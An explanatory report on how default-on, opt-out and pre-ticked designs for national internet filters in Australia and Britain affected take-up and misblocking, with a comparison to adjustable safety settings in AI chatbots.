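# Default Safety Settings and Opt-Out Design: Evidence from National Internet Filters, Applied to AI

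## Network filters, defaults and adjustable AI safety settings

An internet filter is software that blocks certain kinds of website, most often pornography, gambling and violent material that parents don't want their children to see. From the 2000s onward, governments in Britain and Australia tried to get filters into family homes. Australia gave away filtering software and later planned to make some blocking compulsory. Britain pressed internet companies to ask customers at sign-up whether they wanted a filter, and later to preselect it.

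Companies that make AI chatbots now face a similar problem. Their products also come with protections, some of which customers can turn up, down or off. Someone has to decide which protections start on, which can be changed, and who may change them. The default, which is the setting that applies when nobody makes a choice, matters a good deal.

### How a network-level filter works

A parent can install a filter on each computer in the house, or the internet provider can run a network-level filter, which blocks sites for every device on the home connection. Ofcom (2014), Britain's communications regulator, described filtering as sorting content into categories and restricting access to the unwanted ones.

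An outside supplier usually keeps lists of web addresses, domain names and server addresses, assigns each a category, and uses automated tools to visit and label new sites. The internet provider then chooses which categories to block, or lets the customer choose. When somebody in the house tries to open a page, the provider's equipment looks up the address and either loads the page or shows a notice instead. In Britain, the four largest providers' filters all covered suicide and self-harm, pornography, file sharing, crime, drugs, violence and hate, according to SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* (2014), a legal society's summary of a later Ofcom study.

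Beyond that common core the providers differed, and outsiders had trouble finding out why. *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms*, a report by the digital rights group Open Rights Group, found that providers had outsourced their filters to firms such as Symantec, whose criteria were neither consistent nor public. BT sent people who reported a wrongly blocked site an automated reply stating that "BT is not involved in this process". The group campaigns against this kind of filtering, but its account of the outsourcing rests partly on the companies' own replies.

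Only the account holder, who usually pays the bill, can change the settings. Most British providers offered several levels of strictness, but a household could use only one at a time. Ofcom considered whole-home coverage a strength because one decision protects every device, but also a weakness because a setting suitable for the youngest child may be far too restrictive for teenagers and adults. Automated tools cannot reliably rate individual videos on a site like YouTube, so some filters block such sites entirely. In 2014, network filters typically did not cover material inside phone apps.

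Filters make two kinds of error. Overblocking means blocking material that the filter's own rules would allow, such as a rape crisis service that a supplier has misclassified as pornography. Underblocking means letting through material that the rules would block, such as a pornographic site that no supplier has listed yet. If a household chooses to block alcohol, blocking a brewery's website is not overblocking, even if the category seems unreasonable. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Ofcom cited European benchmark tests in which tools with little underblocking had a lot of overblocking.

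### Five ways of offering the same filter

A broadband provider can offer the same filter, which blocks pornography and gambling, to a new customer in any of five ways.

| Design | What the customer meets | What happens without a deliberate choice |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | No question. The filter sits in the account settings for anyone who looks for it. | The filter stays off. |
| Active choice | A page asks whether to turn the filter on, with neither answer selected. | Sign-up stops until the customer answers. |
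| Pre-ticked choice | The same page, with "yes" already selected. | The customer clicks "next" and the filter goes on. |
| Opt-out | No question. The connection arrives with the filter on, and the account settings allow the customer to turn it off. | The filter stays on. |
| Compulsory blocking | No question and no setting. | The filter stays on, and the customer cannot remove it. |

A pre-ticked choice is a form of active choice because the customer still sees the question, but it works like an opt-out for someone who clicks through without reading. Public debate in Britain often treated active choice and opt-out as the same thing. For example, the BBC's *Online pornography to be blocked by default, PM announces* covered a plan under which new customers would see a question with the filter pre-selected.

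"Opt-in" has caused more confusion. *The Government's Response to the Consultation on Parental Internet Controls* (UK, December 2012) used the term for adults who ask their provider to restore access to pornography, although they are opting out of the filter.

Active choice also needs a rule for people who ignore the question. British providers often blocked all other browsing until the customer answered. According to Open Rights Group, Sky instead switched the filter on in January 2015 for existing customers who had not responded, so those who did not want it had to opt out.

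### The Australian and British schemes

Australia started with opt-in software. In August 2007 John Howard's government launched NetAlert, which offered parents 15 free filtering products for their home computers, according to iTnews' *ICT industry all nostalgic for NetAlert*. The Labor government that followed closed the A$84.8 million programme in 2008 and turned to filtering by internet providers.

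Testing of that approach began with a ministerial direction in June 2007, under the Howard government. *Closed environment testing of ISP-level internet content filtering* describes the laboratory trial that resulted in 2008. A further test followed in 2009. In *Australia Releases Report on Web Filter Test as Plans Proceed*, Prince (2009) reported that the communications minister, Stephen Conroy, published the findings of the 2009 test on 15 December, as he set out plans for a law.

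The law would have made every provider block overseas material in the "Refused Classification" category, meaning content that Australia's Classification Board will not approve for any audience. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Prohibitions online*, the government meant to build the list partly from material that the public had complained about and the board had classified or was classifying, and partly from foreign agencies' lists of child sexual abuse material. The blocking would have covered a narrower range of material than a family filter, but no household could have switched it off.

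Conroy put the plan on hold in July 2010, pending a review of the classification rules, and by November the government had deferred legislation until at least the second half of 2013, according to iTnews' *Australia's mandatory ISP filtering plan axed*. He dropped the plan on 9 November 2012. Mcguirk (2012), in *Australia abandons mandatory Internet filter plan*, reported that providers had agreed instead to block 1,400 child abuse sites on a list from Interpol, the international police organisation. Customers could not turn this blocking off, and it was only partly voluntary for providers. Under an industry code that the ALRC describes, a provider first volunteered, and the federal police then sent it a formal request under the Telecommunications Act. Complying in good faith protected the provider from civil lawsuits.

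British mobile networks adopted filters before home broadband providers did. The UK mobile operators' *UK code of practice for the self-regulation of new forms of content* (2004) put adult-rated commercial content, such as videos sold through the operator, behind an age check. For the open internet, it committed operators only to offering parents an opt-in filter. The networks began turning filters on by default around 2011, according to Open Rights Group. They reasoned that an operator could not easily know who was using a phone. Customers generally had to prove they were over 18 to remove the filter. Operators set the filter using a framework from the British Board of Film Classification, which gives films their age ratings. Mobile UK's *Codes of Practice* describes an appeal to the board for customers who disagree with how an operator has set its filter.

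Filters on home broadband took longer to introduce and involved more politics. *Letting children be children* (Bailey, 2011), an independent review by the chief executive of the Mothers' Union charity, recommended active choice. BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media published a code of practice that October and offered the choice to all new customers within a year. Some campaigners and MPs wanted filters on by default, so the government held a consultation in the summer of 2012. Only 35 per cent of the parents who replied favoured default filtering. Ministers took this as a sign of low demand, although the figure is a poor guide to parents in general because the respondents had chosen to take part. In its response, the UK Government also repeated expert advice that default filtering could give parents a false sense of security, and asked providers to steer parents towards the controls instead.

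Seven months later, on 22 July 2013, the prime minister, David Cameron (2013), announced in *The internet and pornography* an agreement with the same four companies, which supplied almost nine in ten homes with internet connections. By the end of that year, new customers would see the filter option already ticked. By the end of 2014, the companies would put an "unavoidable decision" about the filter to their existing customers, almost 19 million households. Only the account holder, who had to be an adult, could change the filter afterwards.

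TalkTalk already had a network-level filter. Sky launched one in November 2013 and BT in December, and Open Rights Group's *Adult content filtering regulation* lists Virgin Media's for February 2014. Sky later went further than the agreement. Its policy director told the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications that its filter was "on by default" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2018).

The companies agreed to this after private meetings with ministers and officials. No statute required it, although Cameron had warned that he would take further action if they failed to protect children. Parliament legislated only in 2017, after new European rules on equal treatment of internet traffic made it unclear whether the filters were legal. The clause it passed allowed providers to filter for child protection if their terms of service said so, but did not require it.

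### Adjustable safety settings in AI systems

An AI safety setting controls which requests an AI system will carry out and which it will refuse. It is adjustable if the businesses or people using the system may change it. Otherwise, it is a fixed limit.

An AI product can involve more parties than a broadband contract. The provider is the company that makes the AI model, an operator is a business that builds a product on that model, and the user is whoever types the questions. In a homework app, the app company is the operator and the pupil is the user, while a parent or school may be the account holder. A provider that runs its own chatbot is also the operator. The provider decides what operators may change, and operators decide how much of that freedom to pass on to users.

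The settings have three layers. The deepest is the behaviour that the provider trains into the model. The provider shows the model examples of good replies and rewards the answers it prefers, until the model tends to refuse some requests and handle others with care. This layer contains no list of banned topics that someone could edit, but an operator can still shift the behaviour with standing instructions. For example, an operator can tell the model in the homework app to avoid sexual topics, or tell one in a tool for hospital pharmacists to discuss lethal doses plainly. The effect of these instructions depends on what the provider has trained the model to accept.

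A separate filter is a program that checks the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both. It scores the text for categories such as sexual content, hate or self-harm and blocks anything above a threshold. Operators can sometimes raise or lower the threshold for each category. This layer most resembles a network-level filter, and an operator with access to it can remove it without changing the model.

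A restricted account mode applies to a person's account. On a teenager's account, it might tighten the other two layers, switch off certain features and give a parent some control. The account holder may turn it on, or the provider may if it estimates from the user's behaviour that they are under 18.

A request has to pass every layer that is switched on, so the model may still refuse it after an operator turns off the separate filter. Users often cannot tell which layer caused a refusal. A request that the system's own rules allow has been wrongly refused if any layer blocks it, which is the AI equivalent of overblocking.

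The comparison with internet filters is weaker in two respects, because AI systems make decisions differently and are harder for outsiders to check. A network-level filter classifies each website in advance and applies the same classification to everyone who has that filter on. Outsiders can check these classifications using Open Rights Group's public tool, which has indexed over 35 million websites. An AI system assesses each request as it arrives, along with the surrounding conversation, so it can answer a nurse's question about overdoses but treat the same question differently when it comes from someone who has just described wanting to die. This is far more precise than blocking a whole site, but outsiders have no list to inspect, and a small change in wording can change the outcome.

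The two cases also differ in who gets hurt: a household that turns off its pornography filter mostly bears the consequences itself, even if an adult makes the decision and a child sees the material, whereas someone who gets an AI system to help write malicious software puts strangers at risk. Cameron separated these kinds of risk in internet policy by asking search engines and internet companies to block images of child abuse for everybody, while leaving legal pornography to the adult in charge of each account. An AI product may put both kinds behind a single control, so that a novelist who loosens it to write a sex scene also loosens a protection for other people.

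## How many households kept the filters on

Australia and Britain tried an opt-in, a pre-ticked choice and an opt-out on millions of households. Nobody assigned households to a design at random, so these rollouts are natural experiments. Any comparison must allow for differences between the companies, their customers and their filters.

### Free software in Australia

NetAlert was opt-in, and a parent had to hear about the offer, pick a product, download or order it, and install it. According to *Netalert a "Failure"* (McNevin, 2008), the Howard government expected 2.5 million households to sign up, and advertising cost more than A$15 million.

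By February 2008, about six months after the launch, people had downloaded or ordered just over 144,000 copies, which is less than 6 per cent of the target. The communications department estimated that only 29,000 of these were still in use, about one in five, or about 1 per cent of the target. The advertising alone had cost more than A$500 for each copy in use.

Stephen Conroy, who cited these numbers when he declared the scheme a failure, had a political interest in them because he wanted internet providers to do the filtering instead. The number of copies can also exceed the number of households, since a family with two computers needed the software on both. iTnews later reported that Dana Wortley, a Labor senator, put adoption at 12 per cent of the target market. That is about twice what 144,000 copies would give, so Wortley may have used a later count or a smaller target. Wortley's figure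 for continued use, about 1 per cent, matches the department's.

NetAlert's figures cannot isolate the effect of a default, because installing software takes much more effort than ticking a box. But even though parents had gone out of their way to get the filters, most of the 144,000 copies were never used or fell out of use, leaving 29,000 in use.

### The pre-ticked question in Britain

British broadband companies removed almost all of that work by asking new customers during set-up whether they wanted the filters on. Ofcom found that the four largest companies all had "yes" already selected.

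Most new customers still ended up without the filter. Ofcom published its first take-up figures in July 2014, and only TalkTalk's was above 10 per cent, according to ISPreview's *UK ISP Adult Internet Website Blocking Report Finds Limited Take-up* (2014). In December 2015 Ofcom published figures for all customers, new and existing, as of that June. By then the companies had asked virtually every subscriber about the filter, according to ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015). Open Rights Group used the 2015 percentages to estimate how many homes had a filter running. Only TalkTalk supplied an actual number, which it confirmed in 2017.

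| Company | New customers, 2014 | All customers, June 2015 | Homes with a filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 5% | 6% | 550,000 (estimate) |
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% | 2 million (estimate) |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% | 450,000 (confirmed) |
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12.4% | 650,000 (estimate) |

New customers were generally more willing than existing ones to turn the filters on. In June 2015 BT reported that 8 per cent of its new customers and 5 per cent of its existing customers had taken up the controls. Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Debate* (2016) records Baroness Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat peer, reading out these figures in the House of Lords. ISPreview suggested that a question about filters looks less like spam in the middle of an order than when it arrives later.

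Sky is the exception in the table. Its take-up rose from 8 per cent of new customers to between 30 and 40 per cent of all customers within about a year, and Sky households make up more than half of the total in the last column.

### How Sky switched the filter on

Sky increased uptake of its filter, Sky Broadband Shield, by changing the default for customers who did not answer. It had already emailed existing customers to ask whether they wanted the filter, and Sky (2015) reported a response of less than 5 per cent. In January 2015, Sky (2015) announced that it would email customers who had neither activated nor disabled the filter, explain how it worked and invite them to accept, adjust or decline it. If they did nothing, Sky would turn it on.

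Customers who had missed the email could still learn about the filter when it blocked a site. During the day, anyone in the house who tried to open a site that Sky rated unsuitable for children under 13 would see a page with a reminder to make a choice. The account holder could keep the setting, change the level of protection or turn the filter off. Everyone else could carry on browsing sites that the filter allowed.

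Sky finished this rollout by July. It reported that about 70 per cent of the customers involved had kept the filter, and that only 27 people had called for help. In December, after Ofcom's report came out, Sky (2015) said that 70 per cent of the customers it had contacted used some form of filtering and 62 per cent used parental controls. It compared this with take-up of 5 to 10 per cent at the other major companies, which had only asked customers whether they wanted filters.

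On 7 July 2016, Sky extended the policy to new customers by turning the filter on by default (Sky, 2016). It planned to start them on the age-13 setting until 9pm and a looser setting, labelled 18, after that. Sky also promised to write to "millions more" existing customers who had not decided, and to turn the filter on for those who did not reply. TalkTalk had announced a similar policy, but it told Open Rights Group in July 2017 that it still made customers choose during set-up.

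Three months after the change, Sky's policy director, Adam Kinsley, gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications. In a passage Baroness Benjamin later quoted, Sky said take-up was around 8 to 10 per cent when companies asked and 60 per cent once Sky had switched the filter on. A week later, Ofcom officials told the same committee, "Default-on does drive take-up. It is as simple as that," but acknowledged that they had only a small set of data.

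### Why 70 per cent and 8 per cent are not comparable

Sky compared retention with take-up. Take-up is a share of everyone who could have the filter, while retention is a share of only the people who received it by default, which excludes everyone who had already made a decision.

Suppose a company has 100 customers. Fifty of them answered a question about the filter when they signed up, and four said yes. The other 50 never answered, so the company switches the filter on for them, and 35 keep it. Retention is 35 out of 50, or 70 per cent. Take-up is 39 out of 100, because it covers all customers, including the 46 who said no.

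Sky's real figures were similar. About 70 per cent of the customers it contacted had some filtering, but only 30 to 40 per cent of its whole customer base did, or 1.6 to 2.1 million of the 5.3 million broadband customers Sky counted. The share of the whole customer base is the fair figure to compare with the other companies' rates, which were 6 per cent at BT, 12.4 per cent at Virgin Media and 14 per cent at TalkTalk. Sky's rate was still at least double TalkTalk's and at least five times BT's.

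That comparison probably understates the effect automatic activation can have, because by June 2015 Sky had applied it to only some of its customers. Existing customers at BT and Sky, the two companies Baroness Benjamin compared, are a closer match. BT asked its existing customers about parental controls, and 5 per cent had them. Sky switched the filter on for existing customers who did not reply, and 62 per cent of those it contacted had parental controls.

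Even these groups differ slightly, because Sky left out customers who had already decided about the filter, so people with strong views for or against filtering were under-represented. This can explain only part of the gap. Sky's earlier emails cannot have removed many people from the group, because few customers had responded to them. Even if half of Sky's existing customers had already refused the filter, including them would lower the 62 per cent to 31, still six times BT's figure.

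The 70 per cent may also combine customers who never replied to the January email with those who replied and accepted the filter, because Sky described it as a share of the customers it "contacted". Sky did not give a separate retention figure for those who never replied, which could be higher or lower.

### Why the pre-ticked box did so little

More than nine in ten new customers at BT and Sky ended up without a filter in 2014, when the box was pre-ticked, while most of the existing customers whom Sky contacted in 2015 ended up with one, when the switch-on was automatic. This difference is surprising because the two designs should have the same effect on a passive customer. Pre-selection is not weak in general, either. In Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025), an online trial with a mock social media platform, 69 per cent of children kept a protective option that was already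 selected.

Sky's own explanation was that people setting up a connection are in a hurry and many distrust pop-ups, so they ignore the question or click away. By July 2016 it had added that some customers "automatically click no without considering the implications". In *ISP Sky Broadband Adopt Default-On Approach to UK Internet Censorship* (2016), ISPreview wondered what evidence Sky had for this. That was a fair question, because Sky was defending a controversial policy and published no study of how customers behaved on the page.

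Some independent evidence supports the idea that people did not take in the question. In 2015, after the companies had asked nearly all their subscribers, only 57 per cent of parents of 5- to 15-year-olds told Ofcom that they were aware of such filters. Some of the rest will have been parents whose partner had set up the broadband.

But inattention should have raised take-up on a pre-ticked page. Inattention can lower take-up only if skipping the question leaves the filter off, and there are signs that it often did. Sky complained that customers who clicked away missed the opportunity to turn the filter on, which suggests that clicking away left it off. In 2016, Sky also referred to millions of customers who had not yet decided, which is hard to reconcile with a choice that was supposed to be unavoidable.

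Ministers had been promised pre-ticked boxes, but some companies may not have used them. Ofcom recorded pre-ticked boxes at all four companies, but other accounts conflict with this. Sky told the Lords committee that it used to ask customers, "Do you want it on, yes/no?", and Baroness Benjamin described BT's approach as active choice. BBC News' *New broadband users shun UK porn filters, Ofcom finds* reports that TalkTalk attributed its relative success to its option being pre-ticked, which suggests that its rivals' options were not. If the pages at BT and Sky made "no" as easy to choose as "yes", or left the filter off when people skipped them, that would explain much of the puzzle, because those companies were running something closer to an opt-in.

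The best evidence that the unavoidable question had an effect comes from TalkTalk, where take-up rose from 20 per cent to 36 per cent after the company introduced it. ISPreview thought publicity might have helped, since coverage of the new filters had often mentioned TalkTalk. TalkTalk had also been running its filter since May 2011, more than two years longer than Sky or BT. Its lead did not extend to existing customers, and take-up across its whole customer base was only 14 per cent.

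Most new Virgin Media customers had an engineer install their connection. Ofcom reported that the company believed that in many cases the engineer completed activation and bypassed or ignored the filtering question. As a result, only about 35 per cent of new customers saw the question. This was a serious failure in the process, but it does not explain the low take-up. Of the Virgin Media customers who chose the filter, 87 per cent did so after activation. The other 13 per cent made up about half a per cent of all new customers. Even if all of them came from the 35 per cent who saw the question, fewer than 2 in 100 of the people who saw it accepted the filter during activation.

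The episode is more useful as evidence of what happened when a customer made no choice. Virgin Media's filter stayed off if the engineer skipped the question, while Sky's came on in 2015 if the customer ignored the email.

Another possible explanation is that Sky Broadband Shield also blocked sites that spread malware or tried to steal passwords, so a customer with no interest in blocking pornography had a reason to keep it. The effect on the figures seems to have been small. In Baroness Benjamin's breakdown, 61 per cent of customers were on the age-13 setting, 1 per cent on the stricter PG setting and 8 per cent on the 18 setting. The 13 and PG groups add up to the 62 per cent that Sky counted as using parental controls, so that figure apparently already excludes the people who kept the security features and little else.

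Households without children matter more. The filters were meant to protect children, so households without them had little reason to accept one. Low take-up among all customers is therefore a poor measure of what parents wanted. If 30 of every 100 customers have children at home and 5 of the 100 take the filter, up to 17 per cent of the families could have it. In Ofcom's 2015 survey, 26 per cent of parents of 5- to 15-year-olds said they used their provider's filter, while 6 per cent of all BT customers had one.

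The same point makes Sky's 62 per cent retention rate look less like a success. Open Rights Group noted that Sky switched the filter on whether or not a household had children. A national broadband company is unlikely to find children in 62 per cent of the homes it contacts, so some childless homes were probably running parental controls. Many of those adults would presumably have said no if they had been asked at sign-up and had read the question.

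No single explanation is complete, and Ofcom's take-up figures can't show which is right, because they don't distinguish customers who read the question and unticked the box from those who never answered it. Most plausibly, two things changed when Sky moved to automatic activation. People who ignored the question went from unfiltered to filtered. People who would have refused if asked at the right moment now had to notice the filter and go to some trouble to remove it.

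### What it took to switch a filter off

Refusing the filters was easiest at sign-up. The person at the screen was usually the account holder, who had the authority to decide and only had to change one answer on a page that was already open.

After Sky switched its filter on, the account holder could remove it at any time by going to the account settings or following the prompt on a blocked page, then logging in and choosing a looser level or none. In January 2015 Sky also set up a web page where customers could decline the filter before it arrived. Opting out takes a few minutes for a bill payer who remembers the password. The 27 calls for help suggest that few people got stuck, but the number could also be low because few people tried to opt out.

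Turning the filter off was harder for everyone else in the home. A lodger, an adult child or a partner whose name was not on the bill had to ask the account holder, and might have to explain which site they wanted to visit. Open Rights Group listed this as one reason people live with filters they might not choose. Another was that some households have young children and want to keep the filter on.

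Turning filters off took more effort on mobile networks, which generally required customers to prove their age. Some networks asked for an identity document such as a passport, and Open Rights Group pointed out that some adults are unwilling to hand one over. Turning a filter on requires no proof. The networks may have filtered by default for longer than Open Rights Group's date of 2011 suggests, since Mobile UK's *House of Lords Communications Committee* (2017) puts the start at 2005.

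Ofcom's take-up figures for 2014 and 2015 covered only the four broadband companies, so they don't include how many mobile customers kept the filter. Even a high number would be hard to interpret, because an adult who leaves a mobile filter on may approve of it, may not have noticed it, or may not want to send a passport to a phone company.

### Whether people knew about the filter or wanted it

Sky saw its results as proof of hidden demand. In December 2015 it wrote of its customers, "It's not that they don't want filtering," and argued that they had just missed the chance to turn it on. It also claimed that telling customers about the default made them take a much more active interest in the product.

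The breakdown of settings barely supports that last claim. Sky offered several levels, a custom list and different rules for different times of day. Of the 70 per cent who kept some filtering, nearly nine in ten were on the age-13 setting that Sky had picked for them. Perhaps that setting suited most homes, but the pattern would be the same if those customers had never looked at the settings.

Some of them may have had no reason to look. The block page appeared when someone tried to open an unsuitable site during the day, so a household that visited such sites only late in the evening, or never, might not have seen it for months. If they had also missed the email, they would have kept the filter without knowing it was there. Open Rights Group complains that, with filtering in general, not everyone who has a default filter knows it is on.

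It would have helped to ask a random sample of the customers whose filters Sky had switched on whether they knew about the filter and whether they would choose it if they were starting again. Sky's announcements gave no figures on either question.

Ofcom surveyed parents in general, and their answers suggest that years of unavoidable questions and default settings had a limited effect on what they knew.

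| Ofcom survey reported in | Parents aware of network-level filters | Parents using them |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 50% | 21% |
| 2015 | 57% | 26% |
| 2016 | 58% | 31% |
| 2019 | just over half | about a third |
| 2022 | 61% | about a quarter |

The first three rows cover parents of 5- to 15-year-olds. The last two come from ISPreview (2019) and ISPreview's *A Quarter of UK Parents Use Content Filters from Broadband ISPs* (2022), and may cover a different age range, so the fall at the end could partly reflect a change in who answered. The share of parents who knew the filters existed varied less than the share who used them, and was never much above six in ten. All the figures are parents' own reports, so a parent who never noticed that the filter had come on automatically would be wrongly counted as a non-user.

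Among parents who knew they had a filter, 97 per cent called it useful in 2015 and 95 per cent did in 2016. Baroness Benjamin argued from this that more parents should be encouraged to use one. The inference is weak, because people who choose a product and keep it are bound to think better of it than people who turned it down.

About half of the parents who did not use filters told Ofcom in 2015 that they preferred to talk to their children and supervise them in other ways. Four in ten said they trusted their child to be sensible, and around two in ten said an adult was always present. If Sky had switched the filter on for one of these parents and nobody in the house had run into a blocked page, that home would count among the 70 per cent.

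## What the filters blocked by mistake

People who ran into a blocked page could rarely tell whether the filter had classified the site correctly. Testers can measure a filter's accuracy by running it on sites whose content they already know. The share of harmless sites it blocks is its overblocking rate, and the share of unsuitable sites it lets through is its underblocking rate. Both rates depend heavily on which sites the testers choose.

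### Australia's two accuracy tests

An Australian laboratory trial in 2008 tested six network-level filters. According to Electronic Frontiers Australia's *EFA says filtering trial a failure*, the filters wrongly blocked between 1.3 and 7.8 per cent of the websites tested, averaging about 4 per cent. They let through between 2 and 13 per cent of the material they should have blocked. Electronic Frontiers Australia campaigned against compulsory filtering, but it took these figures from the communications regulator's report.

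The most accurate filters were also often the slowest. One filter slowed the connection by only 2 per cent, while the other five slowed it by 21 to 86 per cent. A provider with millions of customers therefore had a commercial reason to pick a faster, less accurate filter.

The 2009 pilot moved testing onto working networks. iTnews' *Government ignores Enex warning on over-blocking* reports that a testing company, Enex Testlabs, checked the filters of nine internet providers against three lists. The first was the regulator's blacklist of specific web addresses, and all nine providers blocked every address on it. Six of them also tried to block broad categories such as gambling, nudism and sex. Enex tested these six on the other two lists, one of unsuitable sites and one of harmless sites, neither of which the filter suppliers had seen.

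In Enex's tests, the category filters blocked between 78.8 and 84.65 per cent of the unsuitable sites and between 2.44 and about 3.37 per cent of the harmless ones. Enex called the rate for harmless sites high and said a rate below 2 per cent would count as low. It had chosen some of the harmless pages to provoke mistakes, including pages about sperm whales and robin redbreasts, so the rate on ordinary sites may have been lower.

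Blocking a fixed list is much easier than blocking a category. The equipment only has to match the requested address against a list of addresses that somebody has already judged, whereas a category filter needs a supplier to judge millions of sites, mostly by machine. Even so, some filters at first mishandled addresses that contained spaces or question marks, and OpenNet Initiative's *Leaked paper sheds light on filtering failures* (2009) reported that the question-mark fault blocked every YouTube address. The providers and their suppliers fixed the problems Enex found with the blacklist.

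Stephen Conroy then announced that providers could filter a defined list "with 100% accuracy". The Australian news site Crikey agreed, provided that nobody ever made a mistake. A filter that matches its list perfectly will still block any address listed in error. Conroy planned to make the fixed list compulsory and to give grants to providers that sold category filters as an optional extra, so households would have had the less accurate filters only if they asked for them.

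Enex described the pilot's results as an improvement on its earlier testing. The worst overblocking rate did fall by more than half, but underblocking rose from 2–13 per cent in 2008 to 15–21 per cent in 2009. The two tests may have used lists of different difficulty. In *Green light for internet filter plans*, mailing-list contributor rene (2009) pointed to a filter supplier's reported claims, which implied that all six providers had used its product. If so, the narrow range of error rates in 2009 comes from one product and is little evidence of how others on the market would perform.

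### What a stricter setting gained and cost

A 2002 American study by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, measured the effect of making filters stricter. The researchers imitated the way teenagers search the web, running 24 searches on health topics and 6 for pornography. They sorted the results into 2,467 health sites, 413 pornographic sites and 1,623 others, then tested seven filtering products on them, each at two or three levels of strictness. Six of the products were common in schools and libraries, and the seventh was for home computers.

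| Setting | Health sites blocked (average) | Pornographic sites blocked (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

Suppose a library's users try to open 1,000 health sites and 1,000 pornographic ones. Moving from the loosest setting to the middle one blocks 30 more pornographic sites and 36 more health sites, a trade-off some librarians might accept. Moving from the middle setting to the strictest blocks another 10 pornographic sites but another 190 health sites.

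Some of those 190 blocks would not count as overblocking, because blocking a page about contraception is correct under a strict setting that covers all sexual material. That distinction matters when judging the supplier's competence, but a teenager who needs the page is blocked either way. The blocking of health sites also depended more on the setting than on the product.

Even the loosest setting blocked about 10 per cent of the health sites that came up in searches for terms such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay", which was higher than its average rate. Young people are more likely to look these subjects up in private than to ask a parent, so the filters were blocking the information that was hardest for them to get elsewhere.

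KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), a summary by the health foundation that funded the research, concluded that filters could block pornography without doing much harm to health searches, but only if institutions avoided the most restrictive settings. But InternetNews' *Study* reported that many schools, libraries and parents used the most restrictive level.

Sky chose the starting filter level for the customers whose filters it switched on, and most of those who kept some filtering stayed on that level. The starting level can therefore determine how much useful material a household loses, even if everyone is free to change it.

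### One site in five

Open Rights Group began testing the British filters in July 2014 with a public tool called Blocked. The group bought connections from the main broadband and mobile companies and switched their filters on. When someone enters a web address, the tool requests it through each connection and records whether it receives the page or a block notice.

Open Rights Group's *ORG's Blocked project finds almost 1 in 5 sites are blocked* gave the first results. The group had tested more than 100,000 sites, and over 19,000 of them were blocked by at least one provider. The group concluded that overblocking seemed much more widespread than it had thought.

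The 19 per cent is a block rate, the share of sites that a filter blocks for any reason, right or wrong. The group had started with the 100,000 most visited sites in the world, and many of those are pornographic sites that the filters are meant to block. It also counted a site as blocked if even one provider blocked it.

Strict settings inflated the figure further, because the project tested TalkTalk at a stricter setting than the company recommended. In its 2019 report, Open Rights Group described TalkTalk's Kidsafe and BT's Strict filter as more intensive options, intended particularly for homes with younger children. It reported that about 10 per cent of top sites were blocked by at least one filter on default settings, and 20 per cent on strict ones.

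By 2019 the project had tested over 35 million sites and found more than 760,000 blocked, or about 2 per cent. The list had grown to include millions of obscure sites, which are less likely to be pornographic, so the lower rate does not mean that the filters had improved.

Disagreement between providers is better evidence of error than the block rate. All four mobile networks were supposed to apply the same British Board of Film Classification framework, so they should have blocked the same sites. But all four blocked only 72,000 of the roughly 174,000 sites that at least one of them blocked. For most of the other sites, at least one network must have misapplied the framework, though the comparison can't show whether the mistake was blocking the site or allowing it.

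### How a small error rate produces many wrong blocks

To calculate a filter's error rate, someone has to decide which sites it should block. Rowe and King (2015), in *An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers' Web Filters*, used DMOZ, a directory in which volunteers sorted websites by subject. They took about 6.3 million results from the Blocked project and compared each site's DMOZ category with the categories each company said it blocked by default. King worked for Open Rights Group, and Rowe was at Lancaster University.

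| Filter | Allowed sites wrongly blocked | Unsuitable sites caught | Blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 0.6% | 62% | 42% |
| Sky | 0.3% | 24% | 19% |
| TalkTalk | 0.5% | 18% | 48% |
| Virgin Media | 0.2% | 51% | 11% |
| EE | 0.2% | 64% | 28% |
| O2 | 0.2% | 70% | 22% |
| Three | 0.4% | 63% | 18% |
| Vodafone | 0.3% | 57% | 8% |

The paper's abstract puts overblocking at 2 to 6 per cent, ten times the rates in its results. This looks like a misplaced decimal point. The lower figures also fit better with Open Rights Group's later count. In that count, BT blocked 1.22 per cent of the sites tested, so it is unlikely to have blocked 6 per cent of the harmless ones.

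The first and last columns are consistent because harmless sites vastly outnumber those the filter was meant to block. Vodafone blocked only 3 in every 1,000 sites it should have allowed, yet more than nine in ten of its blocks were wrong.

Suppose a filter checks a million websites, of which 10,000 belong to categories it is meant to block. If it blocks 60 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the 990,000 harmless sites, it blocks 6,000 sites correctly and 4,950 by mistake. Even with such a low error rate on harmless sites, about 45 per cent of the sites it blocks are harmless.

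The result depends on how rare the unsuitable sites are. If only 1,000 of the million belong in a blocked category, the same filter makes 600 correct blocks and 4,995 wrong ones, so 89 per cent of its blocks are mistakes. This helps to explain Vodafone's low score, because Vodafone blocked fewer categories than TalkTalk and so had fewer sites to block correctly. In general, if a share *p* of sites should be blocked, and the filter blocks a share *c* of those and a share *e* of the rest, then the share of its blocks that are mistakes is *e*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

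The last column probably makes the filters look worse than they were. DMOZ had no category for hate or self-harm, so if BT correctly blocked a site that promoted self-harm, the comparison could count the block as a mistake. Rowe and King suspected a bias in the other direction, because the directory did not cover 15 per cent of the addresses and filters may do worse on little-known sites. Their weekly figures support this, since accuracy tended to fall over the months, probably because the public was submitting more obscure sites.

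Any such study also needs a rule for borderline pages. American researchers sampled blocked pages for a study published by EFF, a digital rights group, and struggled to find a standard beyond "I know it when I see it". They rejected that as too subjective and instead tried to judge what a court would require under the US law on filtering in schools and libraries. Rowe and King faced the same difficulty with a site that helps gay and transgender people stop smoking. BT blocked it, apparently because it discussed tobacco, which BT's filter covers. Rowe and King counted the block as a mistake, but BT's rules, read literally, would allow it.

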